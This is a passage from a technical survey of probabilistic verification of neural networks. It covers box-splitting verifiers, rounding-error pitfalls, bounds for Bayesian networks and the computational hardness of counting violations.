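2. Select a batch of undecided boxes, beginning with the most probable.
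3. Use CROWN to bound the output on each selected box.
4. If the condition holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it fails throughout, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
5. Split each remaining box in two along one input, and return to step 2.

The program selects the most probable boxes because settling them would tighten the bounds most. It processes them in batches because modern processors can bound many boxes in parallel.

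The choice of which input to split matters more. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box, but this wastes computation on inputs that hardly affect the output. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues tried a cut along each input, used interval arithmetic to get quick bounds for the two halves, and chose the most promising cut.

How PV makes the cut depends on the type of input. It halves a continuous range, and does the same for whole numbers such as age but rounds the cut point. For a category such as marital status, it separates one value from the rest. If an input has no upper limit, PV cuts at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the outermost box soon has very little probability.

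The program also has to know the probability of every box. If the inputs are independent, this is a product:

P(box) = Π (F_i(b_i) − F_i(a_i)), multiplied over all inputs i,

where a_i and b_i are the ends of the box for input i, and F_i(t) is the probability that input i is at most t. For two independent standard normal inputs, each has a 34.1 percent chance of being between 0 and 1, so the box where both are has probability 0.117. PV also accepts mixtures of distributions and Bayesian networks, as long as a formula gives the exact probability of a box.

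The analyst can stop at any time and use the current bounds. For one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and a standard safety property, PV bounded p between 0.17 and 2.92 percent after ten seconds, and between 1.12 and 1.75 percent after an hour. ProVe_SLR, an earlier program, had computed the violation rate as 1.43 percent. Its figures for two other networks also fell inside PV's bounds, which is some evidence that both programs work correctly.

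### Soundness and completeness

PV is sound if its bounding step is sound. It counts a box only after proving a verdict for the whole box, and the boxes overlap only at their edges, so the sums can't overstate either total. *Completeness* is a separate guarantee that the program will eventually answer every yes-or-no question about the probabilities. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is complete under four conditions:

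- As a box shrinks to a point, the calculated range of the output shrinks to a single value. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both satisfy this.
- The program eventually selects every undecided box with positive probability, as it does when it takes the most probable first.
- The program eventually cuts every input that still has a range. Cutting the longest side satisfies this.
- The probability of an output exactly on the boundary is zero, and the quantity in question does not exactly equal its threshold.

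The last condition excludes cases such as a ratio of exactly 0.8 when the requirement is at least 0.8, because the lower bound would rise towards 0.8 but might never reach it. The analyst can avoid this by testing a slightly stricter requirement.

The rule used to choose cuts in the experiments does not satisfy the third condition, because it could go on forever without cutting along one of the inputs. The results are still sound, but the proof of completeness does not cover the version that produced them. Boetius and colleagues describe a variant that cuts the longest side at regular intervals, which satisfies the condition and performs about as well. Completeness also does not guarantee an answer within a given time. In one fairness test, PV reached an answer in 56 seconds for one input distribution but did not reach one within 15 minutes for a more realistic distribution.

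### Combining probabilities to test fairness

Demographic parity compares two approval rates, so a bound on one probability is not enough. PV rewrites the requirement using four probabilities:

[P(approved and disadvantaged) / P(disadvantaged)] / [P(approved and advantaged) / P(advantaged)] ≥ 0.8.

PV expresses "approved and disadvantaged" as a single condition by taking the minimum of two numbers. One is zero or more when the network approves the person, and the other is zero or more when the person belongs to the disadvantaged group. The minimum is zero or more only if both are.

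PV bounds the four probabilities in parallel and combines them with interval arithmetic. Suppose 40 percent of applicants are disadvantaged and 60 percent are advantaged. After a few rounds, the program has shown that the share of all applicants who are both disadvantaged and approved is between 0.15 and 0.19, and that the share who are advantaged and approved is between 0.28 and 0.32. The smallest possible ratio is

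(0.15 / 0.4) / (0.32 / 0.6) = 0.70,

and the largest is (0.19 / 0.4) / (0.28 / 0.6) = 1.02. The threshold of 0.8 is between them, so PV keeps splitting. Once the shares are between 0.163 and 0.167 and between 0.298 and 0.302, the ratio is between 0.81 and 0.84, and the network passes.

Boetius and colleagues tested PV on three small income-prediction networks from an older benchmark. The benchmark's input distributions allow impossible values, such as negative ages. Under these distributions, PV proved that all three networks satisfied demographic parity with a threshold of 0.85. With inputs limited to realistic ranges, PV proved that one of the networks failed under two of the three distributions. All the proofs are valid, but the first set applies only to the unrealistic distributions.

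### How earlier programs divide the inputs

Boetius and colleagues compare PV with three earlier programs that also give deterministic results. The programs differ mainly in how they divide the space of inputs.

| Program | Regions | How it finds them | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | boxes | a logic solver refines the division | fairness requirements |
| SpaceScanner | polytopes | it follows individual inputs through the network | general probabilistic properties |
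| ProVe_SLR | boxes | parallel branch and bound | uniform inputs, with an exact result |
| PV | boxes | parallel branch and bound | general probabilistic properties, with bounds that tighten over time |

FairSquare and PV both add up the probabilities of boxes to get bounds that tighten as they run. FairSquare uses a solver for logical formulas, which takes a lot of computation, whereas PV splits a box and computes bounds for each piece. PV was faster than all three of the other programs in the comparisons by Boetius and colleagues.

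SpaceScanner uses *polytopes*, regions with flat sides at any angle. It runs the network on a specific input and records the conditions that determined the calculation, such as which ReLUs returned zero. The inputs that satisfy those conditions form a polytope, and the network is linear on it. Polytopes can follow a slanted boundary exactly. In the worked example, three polytopes would be enough: the triangle where f is zero, the strip where f is between 0 and 0.5, and the triangle of violations.

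The probability of a polytope is much harder to calculate than that of a box. The best programs for proving that a network never violates a property also split on individual ReLUs, which creates polytopes. According to Boetius and colleagues, the computation needed to integrate over polytopes is the obstacle to using this technique in PV.

ProVe_SLR runs until it has computed the exact rate and reports no bounds before then. Boxes alone can't give an exact answer when the inputs are continuous and the boundary is slanted, because some box will always cross the boundary. An exact count therefore requires a limit on how finely the inputs can vary.

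### Using samples to choose the cuts

Halving a box does not take into account where the boundary between acceptable and violating inputs lies. Suppose a network has one input, uniform between 0 and 1, and meets the property when the input is below 0.3. Two rounds of halving cut at 0.5 and 0.25 and leave an undecided mass of 0.25. If a few test runs instead show that 0.28 meets the property and 0.31 violates it, a cut at 0.295 leaves no undecided inputs below it. If further tests show that 0.297 meets the property and 0.307 violates it, a second cut at 0.302 leaves no undecided inputs above it and reduces the undecided mass to 0.007.

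*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to networks with normally distributed inputs. Its *probabilistic hulls* are boxes with known probabilities. If the inputs are correlated, the boxes are aligned with the directions in which they vary. The program takes the most probable undecided box and runs the network on random points inside it. If it finds both acceptable and violating points, it draws more, favouring those with outputs close to the boundary between the two. It then fits a regression tree, which makes a series of cuts to group points with similar outputs. Each leaf of the tree is a new box, and the program uses CROWN to try to prove a verdict for it.

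The program uses the samples only to choose where to cut. A misleading sample produces boxes that CROWN can't settle, which wastes time but never causes a false verdict. The bounds are therefore deterministic even though the program uses random numbers. CROWN requires the weights, so Li and colleagues' statement that they need the network only as a black box applies just to the sampling.

A normal distribution is unbounded, so the program starts from a large box that contains more than 99.999 percent of the probability. It counts the rest as undecided, so the bounds remain valid.

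Li and colleagues compared their program with ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network, on nine ACAS Xu networks. For the first network, their program put p between 0 and 0.015, and ProbStar put it between 0.003 and 0.066. Their program had the better upper bound on p for all nine networks, but ProbStar had the better lower bound for eight and tied on the other. Their program is therefore more useful for showing that violations are rare, and ProbStar for proving that they occur. The two results can also be combined, which puts p for the first network between 0.003 and 0.015. Combining confidence bounds would require a correction for using two results, but deterministic bounds need none because they have no error rate.

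Li and colleagues also tested their program on networks with a different activation function, comparing it with branch and bound that always cuts the longest side. With a 30-minute limit, the simpler method left 1.1 to 6.3 times as much undecided mass as their program did. They cite PV for the simpler method, but PV's own experiments used a better rule for choosing cuts, so it is unclear whether the new program outperforms PV.

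The stopping rule in the experiments also differs from the one in their proof. They prove that the program can bring the total probability of the undecided boxes below any chosen level. In the experiments on the nine networks, the program stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 0.00001. The many undecided boxes that remained had a total probability of 0.015 to 0.076.

### Rounding errors

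These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In double precision with downward rounding, the computer gets 0 if it adds first, because it can't store 2^53 + 1 exactly, and 1 if it subtracts first.

Rounding can invalidate a deterministic bound in two ways. The verifier may round its own calculations in the wrong direction and report a range that is too narrow. The bound may also hold for the network in exact arithmetic but fail when a computer runs the network, because rounding slightly changes the output.

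In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to find such failures deliberately. They used MIPVerify, a program meant to prove that no small alteration of an image changes its classification, or to find one that does. They took images that MIPVerify had passed and darkened them until the proof only just succeeded. For each image, they found the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the classification, then added tiny random changes, initially of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value, until the network, as actually run, misclassified the image. They tried this with 64 images and five ways of running the network, 320 cases in all, and disproved the verifier's claim in 82. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

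This result undermines a claim about every input more than a bound on a probability, because one counterexample disproves the claim but has almost no effect on p. Rounding changes the verdict only for inputs whose output is extremely close to the threshold. If the error in f in the worked example is at most 0.000001, those inputs have a total probability of about one in a million. The bounds from the third round would still be correct, since p is far from both.

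But the size of the rounding error depends on the network, and someone can design a network to make it large. CROWN could not prove anything about the darkened images, because its ranges were loose enough to leave a margin. That margin is accidental, and branch and bound reduces it, since the ranges become nearly exact on small boxes. Jia and Rinard also designed a network that defeats CROWN. In exact arithmetic, one of the network's neurons is always zero, and CROWN proves this. On a real computer, rounding makes the neuron slightly positive for some inputs, which changes the classification. They add that multiplying the scores by 10 million would make the result look like an ordinary, confident classification. A supplier could use this trick to get an unsafe network past an automatic check.

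The standard solution to the first problem is to round the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so that the range always contains the true value. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that does this. This mode runs on CPUs but not GPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. PV doesn't round this way when it adds up the probabilities of boxes, though Boetius and colleagues say it could be extended to do so.

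Careful rounding in the verifier doesn't solve the second problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that we should verify the deployed network rather than the exact mathematical one, because the deployed network is the one people use. The deployed network's outputs depend on the precision of the numbers and the order of the operations. *TAO* (2025) adds that this order can change with the software and the scheduling of the work, so the same network may produce different outputs for the same input from one run to the next.

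An analyst can allow for this if she can prove that the deployed output is always within some amount E of the exact output. In the worked example, she counts a box as meeting the property only if f is at most 0.5 − E, and as violating it only if f is above 0.5 + E. All other boxes remain undecided. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen without such a proof guarantees nothing. They add that a proof for one implementation may not hold for another with a faster algorithm or lower precision, and recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

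Another option is to change the network so that all weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding to the nearest permitted value removes the error, and the verifier and the deployed network compute exactly the same function. However, Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied how to train and verify such networks much less.

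### Distributions without box probabilities

The method also fails if nobody can calculate the probability of a box. Correlated inputs are a common example, because even a correlated normal distribution has no simple formula for this probability. Boetius and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from independent standard normal inputs and adding a first layer to the network that makes them correlated. PV then divides the space of independent inputs, where the probability of a box has a simple formula. The same approach works for any distribution if PV can bound the calculation that produces it from simple random numbers, though the extra layers may make the bounds looser.

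If the possible inputs form a region that isn't a box, the analyst can enclose the region in one. The probability of a violation is then the probability that an input from the box is in the region and violates the property, divided by the probability that it is in the region. PV can bound both probabilities if the region has flat sides.

The analyst doesn't need exact box probabilities. If she can only prove a lower limit on each box's probability, she can use those limits in both sums. The bounds on p are then wider but still certain.

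Often, however, the distribution is available only through a simulator or a stream of real cases, such as photographs from a car's camera. The analyst then has to estimate the probabilities of the boxes from a sample, which turns the result into a confidence bound. A Clopper-Pearson interval from the same sample is simpler to compute. It is also at least as tight, because running the network on each sampled case determines whether that case violates the property, while some cases would fall in undecided boxes.

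## Bounds for random weights and uncertain input distributions

The methods in the previous section need fixed weights and a known input distribution. Some networks have random weights, and an analyst may know only roughly how the inputs vary, for instance that the noise in a camera image stays within a range. Deterministic bounds exist for both cases, but the experiments cover only small image classifiers and control networks.

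### Two questions about a random network

Training a Bayesian neural network uses data to update a prior distribution over the weights into a posterior distribution. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so most methods approximate it, often with an independent normal distribution for each weight. *Dropout* switches off some of a layer's units at random, usually only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards. Bayesian networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout both predict by averaging the outputs of many random draws. *probly* (2026) uses 100 draws of the weights in its benchmark.

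For such networks, p is the chance that a drawn network fails on at least one input in a set T. Berrada and colleagues object that users rely on the average over draws, so the average has to be right at each input. The two requirements can differ widely. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, and each fails on a different one of the ten inputs in T. Then p is 1, because every network fails on some input. But nine of the ten are right on any given input, and the average prediction of all ten is probably right too.

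The violation probability at any single input in T is at most p, so an upper bound on p is also an upper bound on the violation probability at each input. However, a high p does not imply that the average prediction is bad.

### A worst case over input distributions

Berrada and colleagues let the input distribution be any member of a set. Let c(y) be a score for output y. The quantity to bound is the largest average score that any distribution D in the set can produce:

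OPT = max E[c(output)], over all D in the set.

If c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average score is the violation probability p, so an upper bound on OPT is also an upper bound on p for every distribution in the set. In the experiments, c is the probability that a classifier assigns to one label.

The set of distributions determines how cautious the bound is. If the set contains, for each point in a box, the distribution that always produces that point, OPT is the ordinary worst case over the box. A set of all noise distributions with zero mean and a limited range excludes noise that always pushes in the most harmful direction.

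### Why the multipliers are functions

Lagrangian duality gives an upper bound on the maximum of a quantity subject to an equation. It drops the equation and adds a penalty to the quantity, equal to the difference between the equation's two sides times a number called a multiplier. The penalty is zero whenever the equation holds, so for any multiplier the new maximum is at least as large as the original.

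In a network with fixed weights and a fixed input, the equations link numbers, since each unit's value follows from the values in the layer before. One multiplier per unit is enough. If weights or inputs are random, the equations link distributions. Let h_k(x) be the probability density of the activations x at layer k. Then

h_{k+1}(y) = ∫ P(y | x) × h_k(x) dx, for every possible y.

This is a separate equation for each y, so each y has its own multiplier λ(y), which makes the multiplier a function of the activations. Berrada and colleagues call the method the *functional Lagrangian*.

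Take a network with two layers, where x1 stands for the hidden activations and x2 for the output. For any functions λ1 and λ2,

E[c(x2)] = E[λ1(x1)] + E[λ2(x2) − λ1(x1)] + E[c(x2) − λ2(x2)],

because all the λ terms cancel. No average is larger than the corresponding maximum, so

OPT ≤ max E[λ1(x1)], over all D in the set
 + max (E[λ2(x2) | x1] − λ1(x1)), over all x1
 + max (c(x2) − λ2(x2)), over all x2.

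The original problem involved the whole network, but each of these maximums involves at most one layer, and a program can compute them in parallel. A deeper network adds more terms like the middle one. Bound propagation supplies the ranges of x1 and x2.

The program adjusts the multipliers by gradient descent to make the total as small as possible. A poor search loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, provided the program computes the final maximums exactly or overestimates them. The best choice is λ2 = c, with λ1(x1) equal to the average final score given x1. The last two terms are then zero and the bound is exact. But finding this λ1 is as hard as the original problem.

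### Linear and richer multipliers

In practice the analyst picks a simple family of functions. An example by Berrada and colleagues reduces to finding an upper bound on the average of e^(−X), where X follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1.

The range alone gives a bound of 1, the value at X = 0. A linear multiplier λ(x) = θx gives

max (e^(−x) − θx) + θ × E[X], with the maximum over x from 0 to 1.

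The average of X is 0.54. The best θ is about −0.63, which lowers the bound to 0.66. With λ(x) = e^(−x), the bound equals the true average, 0.61.

Berrada and colleagues give 0.37 for the linear bound because they take the average of X to be 1 and overlook the effect of the cut-off. But 0.37 cannot be an upper bound, since e^(−X) is never below 0.37 and is usually higher. The error is only in the illustration and does not affect the theorem.

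Linear multipliers use only the averages of the random quantities, and they give a simple formula for each unit's maximum. For networks with fixed weights, they reproduce an earlier method based on linear relaxation, and quadratic multipliers reproduce a semidefinite relaxation. Adding an exponential term to the first multiplier uses more information about the input distribution, including how rare large deviations are.

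### Experiments with the functional Lagrangian

The main test uses images unlike the training data, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. A good classifier should give every label low confidence on these images, even after a small change to the image. The score is the probability that a detector based on this confidence ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 50 percent. The table gives the guaranteed score in percent, first with bound propagation alone and then with linear multipliers. The next column gives the score under an actual attack, which is an upper limit on any guarantee.

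| Network | Weights | Change per pixel | Bound propagation | With multipliers | Under attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 2 layers of 128 units | 118,000 | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 | 79 |
| Same | 118,000 | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 | 75 |
| LeNet with dropout | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 29.8 | 71.6 | 106 |
| VGG-64 with dropout | 500,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 29.5 | 67.4 | 420 |

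(The paper lists 2,000 parameters for the Bayesian network, but its layer sizes imply about 118,000.)

The multipliers improve every result, but the guarantees for the two dropout networks are still below 50 percent, so these guarantees do not establish that the detector is better than guessing.

For the Bayesian network, Berrada and colleagues truncated each weight's distribution at three standard deviations, because the method needs bounded ranges. The chance that a draw from the original distribution has all 118,000 weights inside these limits is about 10^−139. The guarantee therefore applies only to the truncated network, and an operator who wants to rely on it has to truncate the distribution too.

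A second test measured the share of 500 digits for which the average prediction provably stays correct. For a network with one layer of 512 units and changes of up to 0.025, the multipliers raised this share from 60.2 to 74.6 percent, but they also raised the time per image from 16 seconds to 9 minutes. An attack left 82.8 percent of the digits correct, so the true share is between 74.6 and 82.8 percent. With two layers of 1,024 units and changes of up to 0.001, the true share is between 42.4 and 74.8 percent.

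The third test used a network with fixed weights and a set of noise distributions. The noise had to be independent for each pixel and at most 0.04 in either direction, with a limit on its tails set by a parameter σ of 0.1. The guaranteed value was 5.4 percent with bound propagation, 5.6 percent with linear multipliers and 23.2 percent with the exponential term, at about 16 minutes per image. The tail limit did not exclude any independent noise with a mean of zero and this range, because by Hoeffding's lemma all such noise satisfies the limit even with σ = 0.04. Using this smaller σ could therefore have given a tighter bound for the same set of distributions.

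Language models are much larger than the networks in these experiments. GPT-2 Small has about 240 times as many weights as VGG-64, and the only random part of VGG-64 was dropout on one layer of 128 units. The final step, which finds the exact maximum for the softmax, also depends on having few labels. The program tries every combination in which each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. With ten labels there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there would be about 10^4771, so a language model would need a different and probably looser bound for this step.

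### Adding up safe sets of weights

The other deterministic method works with p as originally defined. It applies the box-counting of the previous section to the weights. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a small example with two random weights. For an input of 1, the output is

f = max(0, w2 × max(0, w1)),

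where w1 and w2 are independent standard normal variables. The property is that f is at most 1.

| w1 | w2 | Range of f | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | any | 0 | meets | 0.500 |
| above 0 | below 0 | 0 | meets | 0.250 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | meets | 0.116 |
| above 1 | above 1 | above 1 | violates | 0.025 |
| 0 to 1 | above 1 | 0 or more | undecided | 0.054 |
| above 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 or more | undecided | 0.054 |

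These six boxes prove that p is between 0.025 and 0.134. Its true value is about 0.052.

For larger networks, Wicker and colleagues proposed the following algorithm in 2020:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it.
2. Push the input set T and the box of weights through the network together. With interval arithmetic, the extremes of a weight times an activation always lie at one of the four combinations of their end points.
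3. Keep the box if every possible output is acceptable.
4. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes, counting any overlap once.

One minus the total is a deterministic upper bound on p, because the random draws only determine which boxes are checked, as in the program of Li and colleagues. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) add a lower bound on p from boxes in which every network violates the property. They also bound the average prediction by taking the worst output in each box and assuming the worst possible output for all weights outside the boxes, so they don't have to truncate the posterior. For one photograph of a speed limit sign, they proved that the average probability of the correct class stays above 0.81 when each pixel changes by up to 2/255.

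The published figures from 2020 are too high because of an error in the code, though the algorithm is sound. Batten and colleagues found that the program added up the ranges of each weight separately and then multiplied the results. Suppose one safe box covers the lower half of both weights' distributions, and another covers the upper half of both. Each has probability 0.25, so the correct total is 0.5. The program would combine the boxes into the full range of each weight and return 1 × 1 = 1, which includes combinations of low and high weights that it never checked.

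### Why the boxes capture so little

As Boetius and colleagues note, networks usually have far more weights than inputs, so the boxes have many more dimensions than in the previous section. A range of three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7 percent of one weight's distribution, but for 1,000 independent weights, a box with these sides contains only about 7 percent of the posterior. Adding boxes of the same size barely increases this coverage, because covering the rest would take exponentially many.

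Larger boxes are more effective. Even with a million weights, a single box would contain half the posterior probability if it extended about five standard deviations each way. Proving that box safe is hard because the proof has to cover networks in which all million weights take their worst values at once.

Batten and colleagues therefore enlarge each box until the proof fails. A second version uses gradients to stretch the box further in directions that should not bring the output closer to a violation. The table gives the average guaranteed minimum probability, in percent, that a randomly drawn network classifies an image correctly after any permitted change. The results for fixed boxes come from the corrected code, and all three methods used the same number of proof attempts.

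| Classifier | Change per pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 units | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 units | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small colour photos, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

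For the digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 units, the only upper bound on p is 1, which is uninformative. The photo classifier had random weights only in its last three layers, and its input images were fixed.

The digit classifiers in the table were also unusually easy cases because their weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001, which makes the sampled networks almost identical. In *probly*'s benchmark on the same kind of colour photos, the posterior standard deviation starts at 0.01 and can change during training.

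### Drawing weights instead

An analyst with the posterior can also draw n sets of weights from it, run an ordinary verifier on each resulting network, and count every network that the verifier cannot prove safe as a violation. A Clopper-Pearson upper bound computed from this count is valid for p even if the verifier leaves some networks undecided. If the analyst draws 3,000 networks and the verifier proves all of them safe, p is below 0.001 at 95% confidence, regardless of how many weights each network has.

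Cardelli and colleagues published statistical guarantees of this kind in 2019, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses their measures to compare networks trained on breast cancer data. Wicker and colleagues argued in 2023 that such bounds may not be sufficient where safety is critical, because they can be wrong. But a moderate number of extra draws can make an error very unlikely. Reducing the error rate from 5 percent to one in a million takes about 13,800 safe draws instead of 3,000. The posterior is also a known formula, so the analyst does not have to question whether the sampled weights are representative, as is usually necessary with test cases. Sampling therefore gives the more useful upper bound for all but the smallest or most nearly deterministic networks.

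### The family and the deployed network

Both methods bound a probability over a family of networks. If p is 0.01, one in 100 networks drawn from the posterior would violate the property somewhere in T. When an operator draws one network and deploys it, p does not determine whether that particular network violates the property. Verifying the deployed network directly does, and is easier because its weights are fixed.

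The average of 100 stored networks is also a fixed function, and a bound on the average over the whole posterior does not apply to it exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 100 random draws is within 0.14 of the posterior average at a given input, with 95% confidence. The analyst can instead treat the 100 stored networks as the entire family, bound the output of each over T, and average the bounds. This gives a deterministic guarantee for the deployed predictor.

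If the operator draws new weights for every query, the randomness is part of the deployed system, and the chance of a violation on any one input in T is at most p. Language models normally run with fixed weights and dropout switched off, so this case does not usually arise for them.

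## How cost grows with network size, and estimates that drop the guarantee

Bounds computed from the weights work well for networks with a few inputs. The computation they require rises steeply as the number of inputs grows, and complexity theory suggests that no exact method can avoid this in general.

### Why counting violations is hard

Suppose the inputs are uniform over a finite set, so that p is the fraction of inputs that violate the property. Boetius and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Marzari and colleagues that counting the violating inputs of a neural network is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P complete"). The class #P consists of problems that ask how many candidates pass a test, where a computer can check each candidate quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the candidates are inputs, and checking one means running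 the network once. A problem in #P is complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class.

Neural networks are this hard to analyse because they can compute logical formulas. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, the network from the earlier worked example, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), returns 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "x1 and x2". The expression 1 − x computes "not x". Every logical formula can be built from "and" and "not", so it can be converted into a ReLU network of similar size. If we define a violation as an input that makes the formula true, a program that counts violations for any network can also count the solutions of any formula. Every problem in #P reduces to counting such solutions.

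Counting can be hard even when finding one violation is trivial. A formula of the form "(a and b) or (c and not d) or (b and e) or …" is true if any of its brackets is true, so setting a and b to true gives a solution. To count all the solutions, a program has to avoid counting those that satisfy several brackets more than once. The textbook method adds the solutions of each bracket, subtracts those that two brackets share, adds back those that three share, and so on. With 50 brackets, this sum has about 10^15 terms. Nobody knows a method that is fast for all such formulas.

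This result concerns the worst case, and Boetius and colleagues point out that it does not determine which problems a program can solve in practice. It also concerns the exact count, but most analysts would be satisfied with an undecided mass of 0.01.

### Growth with the number of inputs

A looser target helps, but splitting boxes still takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. The undecided boxes are those that contain part of the boundary between acceptable and violating inputs. With d inputs, this boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so it crosses roughly (1/s)^(d−1) boxes with sides of length s. Each box has probability s^d under a uniform distribution, so the undecided boxes have a total probability of about s.

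To halve the undecided mass, the program has to halve s, which multiplies the number of boundary boxes by 2^(d−1). In the worked example, d was 2, so the number doubled each round. The table gives rough numbers for a simple boundary that runs across the middle of the input space.

| Inputs (d) | Boundary boxes for an undecided mass of 0.01 | Factor for halving it again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 |
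| 3 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 100 million | 16 |
| 10 | 10^18 | 512 |
| 100 | 10^198 | 6 × 10^29 |

By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% confidence interval with a total width of 0.01 takes about 74,000 samples, and halving the width takes four times as many. Neither number depends on d. By this rough count, sampling needs fewer steps when there are four or more inputs, although a box and a sample take different amounts of computation. A real network can need fewer boxes than the table suggests if some inputs hardly affect the output, because the program then rarely has to cut along them.

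The published results for PV, the branch-and-bound program of Boetius and colleagues, fit this pattern. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have five inputs, so the gap between the bounds should shrink with the fourth root of the number of boxes. Sixty times as much computation should reduce it by a factor of 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for two of the three networks tested and by a factor of 7 for the third, where violations are rarest. Sampling for 60 times as long narrows a confidence interval by a factor of 7.7 for any network.

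At the rate of the fourth root, narrowing the one-hour gap by another factor of 100 would take 100 million hours.

### Running times of the verifiers

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The table shows PV's bounds on p, in percent, for the three ACAS Xu networks. The ProVe_SLR column gives the exact value of p and the running time its developers reported on faster hardware. The last column gives a 99.9% upper confidence bound from ε-ProVe, a sampling-based program.

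| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 (8 h 46 min) | 3.61 (65 s) |
| N4,9 | 0 to 3.31 | 0 to 1.55 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 (12 h 21 min) | 0.73 (20 s) |
| N5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 (4 h 35 min) | 4.52 (57 s) |

After ten seconds, PV had a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe for two of the three networks, and PV's bound is guaranteed to hold. In a longer comparison, PV found a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

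ε-ProVe is designed to list whole regions of safe inputs, which is harder than estimating their share, so this comparison does not show that deterministic bounds are competitive with sampling. Plain sampling does much better. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights, so a desktop processor can run it on a million random inputs in a few seconds. The Clopper-Pearson upper bounds at 99.9% confidence would then typically be about 1.47, 0.16 and 2.25 percent, all tighter than PV's bounds after an hour.

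PV is much faster than other deterministic programs. In the test with boxes around 25 reference inputs, it took 21 seconds per problem on average and at most 209 seconds. The reported average for SpaceScanner is 33 minutes, on better hardware. The two programs worked on different reference inputs, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 90. On the older fairness benchmark, PV solved four more problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. For the problems that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. The networks in that benchmark have two or three inputs and a single layer of one or two neurons.

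To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a series of eight fairness problems based on census data, with one to eight input variables. The network has one layer of ten neurons. With up to three variables, running the network on every possible input was faster than using PV. PV solved each problem with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes, but did not finish the eight-variable problem within an hour.

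### Growth with width and depth

The number of neurons matters less directly than the number of inputs. On the four-variable problem, PV's running time hardly changed when Boetius and colleagues tried single layers of up to 10,000 neurons and networks of up to ten layers with ten neurons each. They warn against generalising from this, because the larger networks were no better at predicting income and may have learned equally simple boundaries.

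Depth also loosens the bounds on each box. On a box so small that every ReLU stays either on or off throughout, a network is linear. If its weights are random and it has 256 neurons per layer, the true range of an output is about equally wide at any depth. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for the first layer, but it treats the neurons in that layer as independent when computing the range for the next. Each further layer widens the computed range by another factor of about nine, because interval arithmetic adds up differences that should partly cancel. After four hidden layers, the range is more than 6,000 times too wide. The factor per layer grows with the square root of the width, so it is about 36 for 4,096 neurons.

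Linear relaxation, the method in CROWN, avoids this loss on such a small box because none of the ReLUs needs an approximation. On a larger box, many ReLUs need one, and the approximation errors in one layer carry over to the next.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add two difficulties. Their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so the calculation is not linear even on a small box, and the verifier has to approximate every product. They also have far more inputs. GPT-2 Small represents each token by 768 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 76,800. Almost all the points in a box in that space correspond to no text, but a proof for the box has to cover them too. None of the networks in the PV comparisons is a language model.

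### Whether a deterministic algorithm could match sampling

Complexity theory gives some reason to believe that there are better deterministic methods than splitting boxes. Sampling can quickly estimate, to within 0.01, the share of inputs for which a logical circuit outputs 1, with a small chance of error. *Derandomization* means replacing such a random algorithm with a deterministic one that is not much slower. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that this is always possible for yes-or-no problems if some problem that a computer can solve in exponential time also requires circuits of exponential size. Under the same assumption, their construction also gives a deterministic estimate of a circuit's share of 1s.

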